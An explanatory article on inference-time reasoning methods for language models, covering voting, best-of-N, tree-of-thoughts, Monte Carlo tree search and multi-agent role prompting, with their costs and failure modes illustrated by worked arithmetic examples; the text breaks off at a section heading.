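# Tree-of-thoughts search and role-based multi-agent prompting for LLM reasoning, with their compute cost and error propagation

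## From a single chain of thought to trees and teams

Tree-of-thoughts prompting and role-based multi-agent prompting are two ways to get better answers from a large language model by calling it many times on the same problem. A tree-of-thoughts program asks the model for several next steps of reasoning, scores them and continues from the most promising. A multi-agent program gives separate calls different jobs, such as solver, critic and judge, and passes text between them. Both grew out of simpler methods from 2021 and 2022, which are still the right baselines. For example, a tree search that costs thirty times as much as one plain answer should beat a vote among thirty plain answers, which costs the same.

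### How a model produces an answer

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, until a stop marker or a length limit ends the output. The probability of a whole answer y to an input x is therefore the product p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · … This procedure never changes a token after picking it, and every later token depends on it.

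A prompt is the model's input text, and a call is one run of the model from prompt to finished output. A call gets information from other calls only through text that the program copies into its prompt.

*From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of generation methods, defines the sampling temperature as the number by which the program divides the model's raw scores before turning them into probabilities for the next token. If two candidate tokens have raw scores of 2 and 1, the higher-scoring token has a 73% chance of being picked at temperature 1, 88% at 0.5, and 62% at 2. Near zero, the program almost always picks the top token and repeated calls give much the same text, so methods that compare several answers to one prompt need a higher temperature.

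### One small problem, three methods

Five apples cost $15. Someone buys six apples and two oranges, pays $50 and gets $20 back. What does one orange cost? Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, asked ChatGPT this question in February 2025 and told it to leave out the reasoning. ChatGPT wrongly answered $5. When Hanada asked for the reasoning as well, ChatGPT wrote that an apple costs $3, six apples cost $18, the buyer spent $30, and the remaining $12 paid for two oranges, which gives the correct answer of $6.

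Chain-of-thought prompting leads a model to write intermediate steps, called thoughts, before its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) did this by putting worked solutions, usually eight, in the prompt. An instruction without worked solutions can also be enough. In figures that Hanada reproduces from later work, accuracy on arithmetic word problems was 17.7% with nothing added to the question and 74.5% with "Let's think about this logically."

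The content and position of the steps both matter. Wei and colleagues had models print a row of dots as long as the equation the problem needed, which gave them extra computation without any reasoning. In another test, the models reasoned only after answering. Both variants scored about the same as using no chain. A written thought helps because later tokens can build on it, which is also why a mistaken thought does damage.

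Self-consistency samples several chains for the same question, ignores the reasoning and returns the most common final answer. Suppose five chains for the orange problem end in $6, $16, $6, $7.50 and $6. The $16 chain omitted the change, and the $7.50 chain subtracted the price of five apples instead of six. The method returns $6. Wang, Wei and colleagues proposed it in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), hypothesizing that correct chains agree with one another more than incorrect ones do. With 40 samples per question, it raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 540B model on grade-school mathematics from 56.5% to 74.4%.

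Majority voting requires answers that a program can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. It also requires wrong answers to vary enough that none is more common than the correct one. If a model forgets the change and answers $16 on half its attempts, and reaches the correct answer of $6 on only a third, more samples make the vote more likely to pick $16. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) analyses this failure and shows that extra samples can, in the worst case, lower the accuracy of a majority vote.

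Best-of-N sampling replaces the vote with a scorer: the program draws N answers, scores each one and keeps the highest-scoring. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a second model as the scorer, using sampled solutions marked right or wrong by their final answer alone. A good scorer can pick the only correct chain out of five, which a majority vote could not do, but a poor scorer can just as easily pick a fluent, wrong chain ending in $16 when the other four end in $6.

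### Best-of-N with and without the answer key

Researchers also use "best of N" for a different number, and confusing the two spoils many comparisons. In the oracle version, a problem counts as solved if any of the N answers is right, so scoring requires knowing the right answer. Cobbe and colleagues call the result test@N; other papers call it pass@N or coverage. If each attempt is independently right with probability p, the oracle version succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. At p = 0.2, ten attempts give 89%, and the figure can only rise with N.

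With a real scorer, drawing more samples may not improve the selected answer, even when it makes a correct one more likely to be among them. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled a small Llama 3 model up to 10,000 times on each of 128 competition-style mathematics problems. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, but the best result from voting or a trained scorer rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. The samples usually included a correct answer, but the selection methods often failed to pick it. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) shows the same pattern on geometry problems with far fewer samples. Going from 8 to 16 samples raised coverage from 60.32% to 68.93%, while a learned selection method stayed near 38%.

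The gap is sometimes smaller. *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling* (2026) reports a median difference of 4.2 points between coverage and majority voting across three models and five test sets, though its samples within a run are not independent.

With a real scorer, accuracy can even fall as N grows. In the experiments by Cobbe and colleagues it rose up to about 400 samples and then declined, which they put down to wrong solutions that happen to fool the scorer. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, work out when this should happen. Let the scores of correct answers have mean μc and standard deviation σc, let those of wrong answers have μw and σw, and let both follow a bell curve. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, then a small sample favours the higher mean and a large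 sample favours the wider spread, because only the single top score counts. The crossover comes at roughly

N* = exp[(μc − μw)² / 2(σw − σc)²].

If the means differ by 1 and the spreads by 0.5, that is about 7 samples. If the spreads differ by only 0.3, it is about 260. So the useful size of N depends on the scorer as much as on the model.

Users can reach the oracle figure on some tasks because a checker, usually unit tests for code or a proof checker, can verify answers without an answer key. On a set of real software issues with unit tests, Brown and colleagues raised the share solved from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250.

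### Branches and roles

Voting and best-of-N choose among finished answers, so the model completes a chain even if it goes wrong in the second line. Tree search evaluates chains before they are finished. In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) treat the problem plus the thoughts so far as a state, have the model propose several next thoughts, and use an evaluator to choose which states to extend. In the orange problem, one branch might continue from "the buyer spent $30" and another from "the buyer spent $50", and a sound evaluator would drop the second before the model did any further arithmetic on it. However, the evaluator must judge unfinished work. In *A Survey of Test-Time Compute*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2025) note that scorers trained to judge individual steps need more human labelling than scorers trained on final answers.

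The other extension divides the work among calls. Each agent is a call, or a series of calls, with its own instructions and its own view of the conversation. In the orange problem, a solver writes out a solution and gets $16, a critic objects that the solution ignores the change, and a judge reads both and settles on an answer. In debate, several agents answer, read one another's answers and revise their own. Unlike voting, which uses only the final answers, these methods also pass reasoning between calls. A critic can correct a mistake that most of the solvers share, but it can also persuade a solver to abandon a correct answer.

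Neither extension needs extra training. Yao and colleagues list this among the advantages of their method. Welleck and colleagues describe it as common practice to use one model as several by varying the prompt, so the proposer, evaluator, critic and judge may all be the same model. Some systems do train a separate evaluator, and their results reflect that training as well as the search.

### Models trained to think at length

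Yao and colleagues ran their experiments on GPT-4 in May 2023, when ordinary chain-of-thought prompting produced a fairly short chain that ran straight from question to answer. A reasoning model, by contrast, is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before its final answer, usually by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The text before the answer is made up of thinking tokens and often includes checks, abandoned attempts and fresh starts.

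*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how an early open example was trained. For each training question, DeepSeek-AI sampled 16 outputs, rewarded correct final answers and the required format, and adjusted the model towards the outputs that scored above their group's average. It did not reward the reasoning itself. In the first version, R1-Zero, outputs grew longer during training, and accuracy on AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Adding self-consistency voting raised accuracy to 86.7%, even though the model already checked its own work.

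*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) identifies "wait" and "alternatively" as frequent signs that the model is reconsidering something it wrote earlier. R1 did this on Hanada's orange problem. Without being asked to reason, it reached $6, wrote "Wait", redid the sums, then set the problem up as algebra and got $6 again.

A prompt does not reproduce this training. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way beat a 70-billion-parameter one that was only instructed to plan first. The larger model did worse with the instruction than without it.

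Reasoning models now do, within a single call, part of the exploration that an outside program supplied in 2023, so a tree or team's gain over GPT-4 with a short chain is weak evidence of a gain over a reasoning model. A single chain is still not equivalent to an outside search, because failed attempts stay in the context and no outside program controls how many alternatives the model tries or when it gives one up.

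Even the direct-answer baseline has become hard to measure. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) told 29 open-weight models to show no working, but the models still answered at length a third of the time. The most accurate of the 36 models in the study gained 2.7 points from chain-of-thought compared with when it was only asked to answer directly, and 16.0 points compared with when it was forced to. Users can no longer switch reasoning off in flagship models.

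### The test sets

Six test sets recur in this literature.

- GSM8K contains about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. Cobbe and colleagues built it.
- Game of 24 gives four numbers and asks for an equation that uses each exactly once to make 24. From 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9).
- HotpotQA asks questions that require facts from two Wikipedia articles.
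- MuSiQue chains two to four simple questions together, so that each answer is needed for the next.
- FRAMES asks questions that draw on several Wikipedia articles and often add a calculation or a comparison of dates.
- MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice examination across academic and professional subjects, with up to ten options per question.

These benchmarks don't suit all the methods equally well. A few lines of code can check a Game of 24 equation, so best-of-N with a perfect checker is a fair comparison there. On HotpotQA or MMLU-Pro, the same procedure would require the answer key. GSM8K leaves little room for improvement, because even the small open models in *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling* have coverage of about 94% on it.

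### Five measures of cost

The number of calls is easy to count but a poor measure of compute, since one call may produce ten tokens or ten thousand. Input tokens are those the model reads, and output tokens are those it writes, including thinking tokens. Suppose a question takes 200 tokens and each answer 300. Ten samples with a vote use ten calls, 2,000 input tokens and 3,000 output tokens. Best-of-10 with a prompted model as scorer adds ten calls, and in each the model reads the question and one answer and writes a one-token score. By the formula in Welleck and colleagues, that adds 10 × (200 + 300 + 1) = 5,010 tokens, all but 10 of them input. A comparison that counts only output tokens would therefore leave out nearly all of the scoring.

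When several calls begin with identical text, the system can process that text once and reuse the result, which reduces the compute spent on input. Branches of a tree benefit because they share the problem and earlier thoughts. Agents whose prompts open with different role instructions can reuse much less.

The dollar cost depends on the price of each kind of token and on the choice of model, so a method that makes more calls can still be cheaper. On the software issues mentioned above, Brown and colleagues found that five attempts per issue with the cheaper DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 29.62% for $10.80 in total, while one attempt with GPT-4o solved 24.00% for $39, at 2024 prices.

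Waiting time depends on which calls can run in parallel. Ten independent samples take about as long as the slowest one. A three-level tree that scores its candidates after each level needs at least six calls in sequence, and each round of a debate has to wait for the previous round. With reasoning models, waiting time can also vary between runs of the same task. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) describes asking ChatGPT to count references. It took under 5 seconds in one conversation and gave a wrong total, but took about 400 seconds in a new conversation and got it right. An equal-budget comparison therefore has to specify which resource is held equal, because two methods that use the same number of output tokens may differ several times over in price or delay.

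## How tree search over reasoning steps works

The designer of a tree-of-thoughts program makes four choices for each kind of problem: how large a thought is, how the model generates candidate thoughts, how it evaluates the resulting states, and which search algorithm selects the states to explore next. The model generates the thoughts and evaluates the states, while an ordinary program stores the tree, builds each prompt and drops the states that score badly.

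### The four choices

A thought has to be small enough for the model to produce several good and different ones, and large enough for the evaluator to judge. The evaluator can tell almost nothing from a single token about whether a solution is on track, and if each thought is a whole solution, the search has no intermediate point at which to intervene. Yao and colleagues used one equation as a thought in Game of 24, one word in a 5 × 5 crossword, and a short plan in a writing task that asked for four paragraphs, each ending in a given sentence.

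The program can generate candidates in two ways. It can send the same prompt several times and collect independent samples, which works for long thoughts such as writing plans because two samples rarely coincide. It can also ask for a list of proposals in one call, so that the earlier proposals are in context when the model generates the next one. Yao and colleagues used this second method for Game of 24 and the crosswords, where thoughts are short and many independent samples would be duplicates.

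The evaluator can score each state separately or compare several at once. In Game of 24, it labels each state "sure", "maybe" or "impossible" based on the numbers still available. It uses trial arithmetic (5, 5 and 14 add up to 24) and rules of thumb (1, 2 and 3 are too small to reach 24). The program runs this evaluation three times per state and adds up the scores. The released code counts "sure" as 20, the middle label as 1 and "impossible" as 0.001, so one "sure" outweighs three votes for the middle label. For the writing task, Yao and colleagues had the model compare five plans and vote for the best, because an unfinished passage is hard to score on its own.

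### Breadth-first and depth-first search

The fourth choice is the search algorithm. Breadth-first search advances all the surviving branches together, one level at a time:

1. Start with a single state, the bare problem.
2. For every state in the current set, have the model generate next thoughts. Each one, added to its state, makes a new state.
3. Have the evaluator score all the new states.
4. Keep the b best, where b is the beam width, and delete the others.
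5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the states contain the planned number of thoughts, then take the answer from the best one.

This suits problems with a small, known number of steps. If the evaluator misjudges the only good state and the search deletes it, the search cannot recover it.

Depth-first search follows one branch as far as it will go:

1. Generate candidate thoughts from the current state and sort them by promise.
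2. Move to the best candidate. If the evaluator scores it at or below a threshold, prune it together with everything that would have followed, and try the next one.
3. If the state is a complete solution, record it.
4. When a state has no candidates left, go back to its parent and continue with the next candidate there.
5. Stop when the search reaches its step limit.

Yao and colleagues used depth-first search for crosswords, which take up to ten words to fill. The program turned the words already in the grid into letter constraints on the remaining clues, and pruned a state if the evaluator found any remaining clue impossible to fill.

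### Game of 24 with 4, 9, 10 and 13

Each thought combines two numbers and puts the result back, so three thoughts use up all four numbers. *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) counts 48 possible first steps, since there are twelve ordered pairs of numbers and four operations for each pair. The table shows a few of these steps in a breadth-first search with beam width 2. Its labels are made up for illustration.

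| Level | Thought | Numbers left | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | sure |
| 1 | 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | maybe |
| 1 | 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | impossible |
| 1 | 4 × 9 = 36 | 10, 13, 36 | impossible |
| 2, from 6, 9, 13 | 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 6 | sure |
| 2, from 6, 9, 13 | 13 − 6 = 7 | 7, 9 | impossible |
| 2, from 4, 4, 10 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 4, 6 | sure |
| 2, from 4, 4, 10 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 8, 10 | impossible |
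| 3, from 4, 6 | 4 × 6 = 24 | 24 | sure |
| 3, from 4, 6 | 4 + 6 = 10 | 10 | impossible |

At level 1 the program keeps the first two states and drops the other two, which are dead ends. The state 4, 4, 10 gets a "maybe" because the evaluator tried 4 + 4 + 10 and 4 × 4 + 10 and missed the solution. At level 2 both surviving branches reach the state 4, 6, so the beam holds the same position twice. After level 3 the model combines the three equations into (10 − 4) × (13 − 9) = 24.

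The search did not need the second state in its beam here. But if the evaluator had wrongly labeled 6, 9, 13 impossible, the search would still have found the answer through 4, 4, 10. A wider beam gives some protection against the evaluator's mistakes.

### The 2023 experiments

Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 100 fairly hard puzzles, numbers 901 to 1,000 of the 1,362 that a website ranks by how long people take to solve them. GPT-4 solved 7.3% when it wrote the equation directly, 4.0% with chain-of-thought prompting, and 9% with self-consistency over 100 chains. With tree search, it solved 45% at a beam width of 1 and 74% at a width of 5.

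The error analysis explains much of the gap. About 60% of the chain-of-thought samples had already failed after the first equation, because the remaining numbers could no longer make 24. A chain that starts with "4 + 9" has failed after three symbols, before the model has calculated anything that would reveal the problem. Tree search generates several first equations and evaluates the numbers that remain after each one.

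Self-consistency is a weak baseline here because a few lines of code can check an answer, so voting is unnecessary. When Yao and colleagues counted a game as solved if any of 100 chains was right, chain-of-thought solved 49% of games. This was slightly better than the tree with beam width 1 and well below the tree with width 5, though the wider tree also cost more per game.

The crossword test covered only 20 games, so one game is worth five percentage points. All the figures below are percentages.

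| Method | Correct letters | Correct words | Games solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 38.7 | 14 | 0 |
| Chain of thought | 40.6 | 15.6 | 1 |
| Tree search | 78 | 60 | 20 |
| Tree search, best visited state chosen with the answer key | 82.4 | 67.5 | 35 |
| Tree search without pruning | 65.4 | 41.5 | 5 |
| Tree search without backtracking | 54.6 | 20 | 5 |

Without backtracking, the program kept filling in the most promising clue for up to 20 steps and could overwrite earlier words. It got a third as many words right as the full search. Backtracking therefore accounts for most of the gain over a single chain.

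The result for pruning is more mixed. The search sometimes abandoned correct branches because GPT-4 did not recognise a word in the puzzle. For example, it took "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", for a misspelling of "agenda". Without pruning, the search found the full solution in four games, three of which the pruned search had failed to solve within its 100 steps. It returned only one of the four solutions, because the program was set to output the deepest state reached. Because of the same rule, the pruned search returned the solution in only four of the seven games in which it found it.

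In the writing task, people compared 100 pairs of passages. They preferred the one written with tree search in 41 pairs and the one written with chain-of-thought in 21, and found the other 38 about equal.

On ordinary questions the gain was small. Yao and colleagues ran a generic version on 100 GSM8K problems. The model sampled five strategies and voted for one, then sampled five solutions that followed it and voted again. Accuracy rose from 86% with one chain to 90%. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that depend on unstated facts, it rose from 82% to 83%. With 100 problems, chance alone could produce the four-point gain on GSM8K. The baseline was also a single chain, while the tree had ten samples and two rounds of voting. Grade-school word problems also offer less to search, since the text mostly determines which operation comes next.

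### Proposing matters more than judging

Yao and colleagues also tested Game of 24 with the work split between GPT-4 and the weaker GPT-3.5. The search solved 74% of puzzles when GPT-4 both proposed and evaluated steps, and 19% when GPT-3.5 did both. Using GPT-3.5 only as the evaluator lowered the success rate from 74% to 64%, while using it only as the proposer lowered it to 31%. The evaluator can only choose among the proposed steps, so even a perfect evaluator can't help if none of the proposed first equations leaves a solvable puzzle.

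Chen and colleagues found the same imbalance with open models. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama model proposed the steps, tree search solved at most 1.85% of Game of 24 puzzles, even with a 70-billion-parameter evaluator, compared with 2.28% for answering directly. When the 70-billion-parameter model proposed the steps, the search solved 33.38% with the small evaluator and 33.76% with the large one. They recommend pairing a large proposer with a small evaluator.

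With a 2-billion-parameter evaluator, the same large proposer solved 10.76%, about the same as its 10.44% with plain chain-of-thought. The evaluator must be competent enough for the search to help, and in this experiment that threshold lay between 2 and 8 billion parameters.

Chen and colleagues also measured where proposals go wrong. In the first two steps, fewer than a quarter of proposals were distinct and kept the puzzle solvable. In the third step, when only two numbers are left, over 78% were, even with the small model. Small models then often failed at the final task of merging the three equations into one, because they copied the worked examples from the prompt.

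The imbalance is smaller when each step has few options. In Knights and Knaves puzzles, the solver uses the characters' statements to work out which of them always lie and which always tell the truth. On these puzzles, tree search raised the small model's score from 17.70% to 21.33% and the large model's from 40.37% to 52.00%.

A weak proposer can also do well if the search can repeatedly generate new proposals from it. *Plan of Thoughts* (Liu, 2024) reports 89.4% on Game of 24 with GPT-3.5 proposing steps and GPT-4 Turbo judging them, roughly the pairing that had solved 31%. The search could continue a branch, go back, or request a new thought at the same point, for up to an hour per puzzle. The 2023 swap therefore shows that proposals are the bottleneck when each state gets one short list of them. The two results also differ in model versions and time allowed, and Liu expects a wider tree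 of thoughts to reach similar accuracy.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Liu's program belongs to a family called Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which researchers developed for the board game Go and which later became part of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo. The breadth-first search above scores a state when it first appears and never revises the score. MCTS keeps running averages instead, and updates them each time it tries out a continuation. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*, a survey by a different group from the one behind chain-of-thought prompting, describe the form used with language models as single-agent, since there is no opponent whose replies the program must anticipate. Each round has four phases:

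1. **Selection.** Starting at the root, the program moves down the tree, at each node picking the child with the best balance of average reward and novelty, until it reaches a node with untried continuations.
2. **Expansion.** The model generates one or more next thoughts, and the program adds them to the tree as new nodes.
3. **Simulation.** From a new node, the model continues quickly to a complete answer, without branching. This continuation is a rollout, and it earns a reward.
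4. **Backpropagation.** The program adds the reward to the running average of every node on the path back to the root, and adds one to each node's visit count.

When the budget runs out, the program returns, for example, the most visited branch or the best complete answer it has found.

For selection, the standard rule is UCT, short for upper confidence bounds applied to trees. At state s, the program takes the step a that maximises

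Q(s, a) + c · √( ln N(s) / N(s, a) ).

Q(s, a) is the average reward of rollouts that went through step a from state s, N(s) is the number of visits to s, N(s, a) is the number of times the program took step a there, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for rarely tried steps. It shrinks each time the program takes the step and grows slowly while the program takes others. A step with no visits has an infinite bonus, so the program tries every step at least once.

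Suppose the program has visited the starting state (4, 9, 10, 13) twelve times, a rollout earns 1 if it makes 24 and 0 otherwise, and c = 1.

| First step | Visits | Average reward | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.14 |
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.79 | 1.04 |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 2 | 0.00 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

The program picks 10 − 4 = 6 by a narrow margin. If that rollout fails, the totals become 1.03 for 10 − 4 = 6, 1.05 for 13 − 9 = 4 and 1.13 for 4 + 9 = 13, so the program visits 4 + 9 = 13 next. That step is a dead end, so its rollout also fails and its total drops to 0.94. The program then visits 13 − 9 = 4. With c = 2, it would have visited the dead end first, and with c = 0, it would always choose the step with the best average so far.

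### Rewards without an answer key

In Go, the simulation phase takes very little compute because the moves are random, and the rules determine who won. A rollout by a language model uses as many tokens as a full answer, and in most uses nobody knows whether that answer is right. Game of 24 and code with unit tests are exceptions, because a program can check the result.

Other systems use a substitute for the reward, such as agreement among answers or a trained scorer. rStar, a system for mathematics, derives its rewards from a majority vote over final answers, so it can reward a wrong answer when the model often makes the same mistake. Trained scorers include outcome reward models, which score finished answers, and process reward models, which score each step. *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling* (2026) describes process reward models as generally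 measuring whether the current step is logically valid. But a search needs scores that reflect whether a step can still lead to a solution. The step 4 + 9 = 13, for example, is correct arithmetic but makes the puzzle unsolvable.

The model can also grade its own rollouts. In Liu's program, GPT-4 Turbo judged whether each finished attempt solved the puzzle, although code could have done it. Self-grading needs no training data, but the grader may miss the same errors that the solver makes. Averaging over many rollouts removes random errors in the reward but not errors that the grader makes every time, so MCTS will send more and more rollouts to a branch that the grader consistently overrates. A second survey, *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), warns that additional rollouts can lower accuracy when rewards track correctness only weakly. Cobbe and colleagues saw accuracy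 fall in the same way with best-of-N when they drew too many samples.

### The variants in use

The 2026 survey groups current MCTS systems by task. The systems differ mainly in what a node contains, where rewards come from, and how a node combines rewards from the nodes below it.

| Task | A node contains | Reward | Combined by | Typical rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and logic | The reasoning so far, or a whole solution | Process reward model, or the model's own critique | Average or sum | 16–128 |
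| Code with tests | A complete block or function | Running the tests | Maximum | 16–64 |
| Questions that need retrieved documents | A retrieval or reasoning step | Step scores plus a score for the answer | Minimum | No figure |
| Agents acting in an environment | The current state and next action | Success plus partial credit | Maximum of averages | 20–50 |

How the search combines rewards depends on the task. A code search can take the maximum, because one program that passes its tests is enough. Mathematical reasoning uses the average, because its scores are noisy and averaging reduces the noise. For answers built on retrieved documents, the search uses the minimum, because the weakest step limits the quality of the answer.

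LLaMA-Berry and MCTSr, two systems for mathematics, differ most from Yao and colleagues' tree because each node is a complete solution and each branch leads to a rewritten version of it. Other systems keep the step-by-step tree and change the selection rule. PG-TD, which writes code, and rStar favour steps to which the language model assigns high probability, so they spend fewer visits on implausible ones. The multi-agent system MASTER also modifies the UCT formula.

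Many groups now run MCTS on training problems before deployment. They keep the best chains of reasoning it finds and train the model or its scorer on them. The model then benefits from the search without repeating it when answering users' questions.

In their 2026 survey, Wei and colleagues put the typical gain from search at 10–40% over greedy decoding for tasks with a reliable checker. Greedy decoding is a weak baseline because it produces a single chain, taking the most probable token at each step, with no voting or selection among samples. On open-ended writing with no right answer, they find that search usually adds little to a strong baseline. They prefer tree of thoughts to MCTS when answers must come quickly or the evaluator is trustworthy, and MCTS when rewards come only at the end or early steps look better than they are.

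### Starting too slowly and pruning too much

The averages in MCTS are unreliable until they include enough rollouts, and a small budget may run out first. In *Beyond Fixed Budgets*, Mahila, Maurya and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the token budget on DPTS, an MCTS method, using Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. On Math500, a set of 500 mathematics problems up to competition level, the search with the 3-billion-parameter model completed at least one answer, right or wrong, on only 29.4% of problems when limited to 3,000 output tokens per problem. With 10,000 tokens, that share rose to 71.2%, and accuracy rose from 23.4% to 45.5%.

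SSDP saves tokens by merging branches. If two sibling thoughts have similar enough embeddings (numerical representations of their meaning), SSDP keeps one and permanently discards the other's unexplored continuations. With a budget of 3,000 tokens per problem, it completed an answer on 68.8% of Math500 problems, more than twice as many as DPTS. Raising the budget to 10,000 tokens hardly helped, because the search ran out of branches to extend after about 2,000.

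Merging did the most harm on GSM8K with the 3-billion-parameter model. SSDP stopped because it ran out of branches on 1,308 of the 1,319 problems, and it reached 23.73% accuracy against 28.35% for DPTS. With the 8-billion-parameter model, SSDP reached 56.56%. Mahila and colleagues suggest that smaller models produce more tightly packed embeddings, so the same similarity threshold merges thoughts that are actually different. They kept both methods' original settings throughout, so tuning might remove some of these failures.

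### How much backtracking a search needs

A search may not need a wide tree if its evaluator is good enough. In *Caterpillar of Thoughts*, Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari (2026) treat generation as a random walk between states, in which the program can return to any earlier state and generate again. They look for the strategy that reaches a correct answer in the fewest generations on average.

If a problem needs n correct steps in a row, and the model gets each step right half the time and can't recover from a wrong one, a single chain succeeds with probability 1/2ⁿ, or about one in a thousand for ten steps. Sampling many separate chains raises the chance that at least one succeeds, but at most in proportion to their number. A program that detects each wrong step and retries it needs an average of two attempts per step, or twenty generations for ten steps.

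To generalise this, let O(x) be the average number of generations that the best strategy needs from state x. The optimal procedure holds on to one state and generates a continuation. If the continuation has a lower O, the program moves there; otherwise it discards the continuation and tries again from the same place. It never has to return to anything older. Drawn as a tree, the result is a single path with dead leaves hanging off it, which explains the name. If L is the set of states with a lower O than x, and P(x, y) is the probability of generating y from x, then

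O(x) = (1 + Σ P(x, y) · O(y)) / P(x, L),

where the sum runs over the states y in L and P(x, L) is the total probability of landing in L. In the example this gives O = 2 + O(next step), and hence 2n in all.

The proof assumes the program has exact access to O, which amounts to having a perfect evaluator. Azarmehr and colleagues show that an efficient search is still possible if the evaluator's errors are random and repeated evaluations average them out. If an adversary may choose the errors, even small percentage errors can make any efficient search fail. Wide beams and returns to much older states therefore mainly protect against a bad evaluator.

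The experiments used a more error-tolerant version of the procedure. It solved 81% of Game of 24 puzzles with an average of 15,300 tokens, including prompts, while tree of thoughts with beam width 5 solved 74% with 19,200 tokens. The 81% is from the better of two runs, and is usable here only because code can check the answers.

### Search inside a single chain

Reasoning models do some of this without an outside program. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) finds behaviour that resembles search in published reasoning from several early models. OpenAI's o1 backtracked abruptly, much like synthetic text written to imitate MCTS, while DeepSeek-R1 moved more smoothly and evaluated itself often. The paper also describes a model that starts on a different approach after a failed attempt, whereas a tree search would branch from an individual step.

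*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reconstructs search trees from what models wrote while playing a game against one another. Models with larger trees won more often, both overall and within model families such as Qwen and DeepSeek. The open model GPT-OSS-120B also built larger trees and won more at its high reasoning setting than at its medium one. The paper treats this as causal evidence that search improves play, since the model's weights were the same at both settings. However, the high setting produces more reasoning of every kind, so the extra wins could also come from more checking or more careful calculation.

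An outside search can still be added to such a model. *DeepSeek-R1* notes that the model's long chains sometimes get stuck on a wrong line of reasoning, and suggests adding majority voting or MCTS. The improvement it reports from these additions comes from voting.

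## How role assignment and debate work

A multi-agent program controls what text each model call receives and where its output goes, whereas a tree-search program controls which partial solutions the model extends. The same model often fills every role, in which case a solver and a critic differ only in the text they receive and where the program sends their replies.

### What a role changes

A role determines an agent's instructions, which part of the problem it sees, and which agents read its output. In the orange problem, the buyer pays $50, gets $20 back and spends $18 on apples. The solver's prompt contains the full question and a request to solve it. Suppose the solver omits the change and writes 50 − 18 = 32 and 32 ÷ 2 = 16. If the program copies only that arithmetic into the critic's prompt, the critic will find nothing wrong, because both calculations are correct. The critic needs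 the question to detect the missing $20. The solver can use the critic's objection to work out a new answer, while a judge that must pick from the existing answers can only use it to reject $16.

A functional role defines an agent's task, as in "Check each step of this solution", while a persona, as in "You are a mathematician", describes who the agent should be without changing the task. The survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026) uses "role" for both functions and behavioural profiles, and notes that designers often combine them, for example by giving debaters different backgrounds. One agent can also perform several functions, such as judge and summarizer.

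Researchers can measure a persona's effect by deleting the sentence that assigns it, because the number of model calls stays the same. Adding a critic requires another call, so a fair test compares the solver and critic with a solver alone that uses the same number of calls.

### Four arrangements

In a pipeline, each agent works on the output of the one before. For the orange problem, one agent might extract the facts (an apple costs $3, the buyer spent $30), the next might solve for the price of an orange, and the last might check the result. Two systems from 2023 use pipelines to write software. MetaGPT passes documents from a product manager to an architect to an engineer, and ChatDev runs design, coding and testing as a chain of conversations between two agents at a time. CAMEL, from the same year, uses a single pair of agents, in which one plays a user who gives instructions and the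 other plays an assistant who carries them out.

Agents can also work in parallel and send their results to an aggregator. One could set up an equation, another could go through the purchase item by item, and another could estimate a plausible price. The aggregator reads all three results and writes one answer. If it instead picks the most common answer, the arrangement is self-consistency with a different prompt for each sample.

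In a hierarchy, a coordinator divides the problem and assigns the parts to workers. It might prompt one worker for the price of an apple and another for the total the buyer spent, get back $3 and $30, and work out the rest. Each worker receives only its own part, so the result depends on how the coordinator words each prompt. If the coordinator prompts for the amount the buyer handed over instead of the amount spent, the worker correctly returns $50, but the final answer is wrong.

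Debate, by contrast, gives every agent the whole question.

| Arrangement | What an agent reads | Who reads its output |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | The previous agent's output, sometimes with the question | The next agent |
| Parallel roles | The question | The aggregator |
| Hierarchy | The part the coordinator assigned | The coordinator |
| Debate | The question and other agents' latest answers | The other agents, then a vote or a judge |

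### Does a persona raise accuracy?

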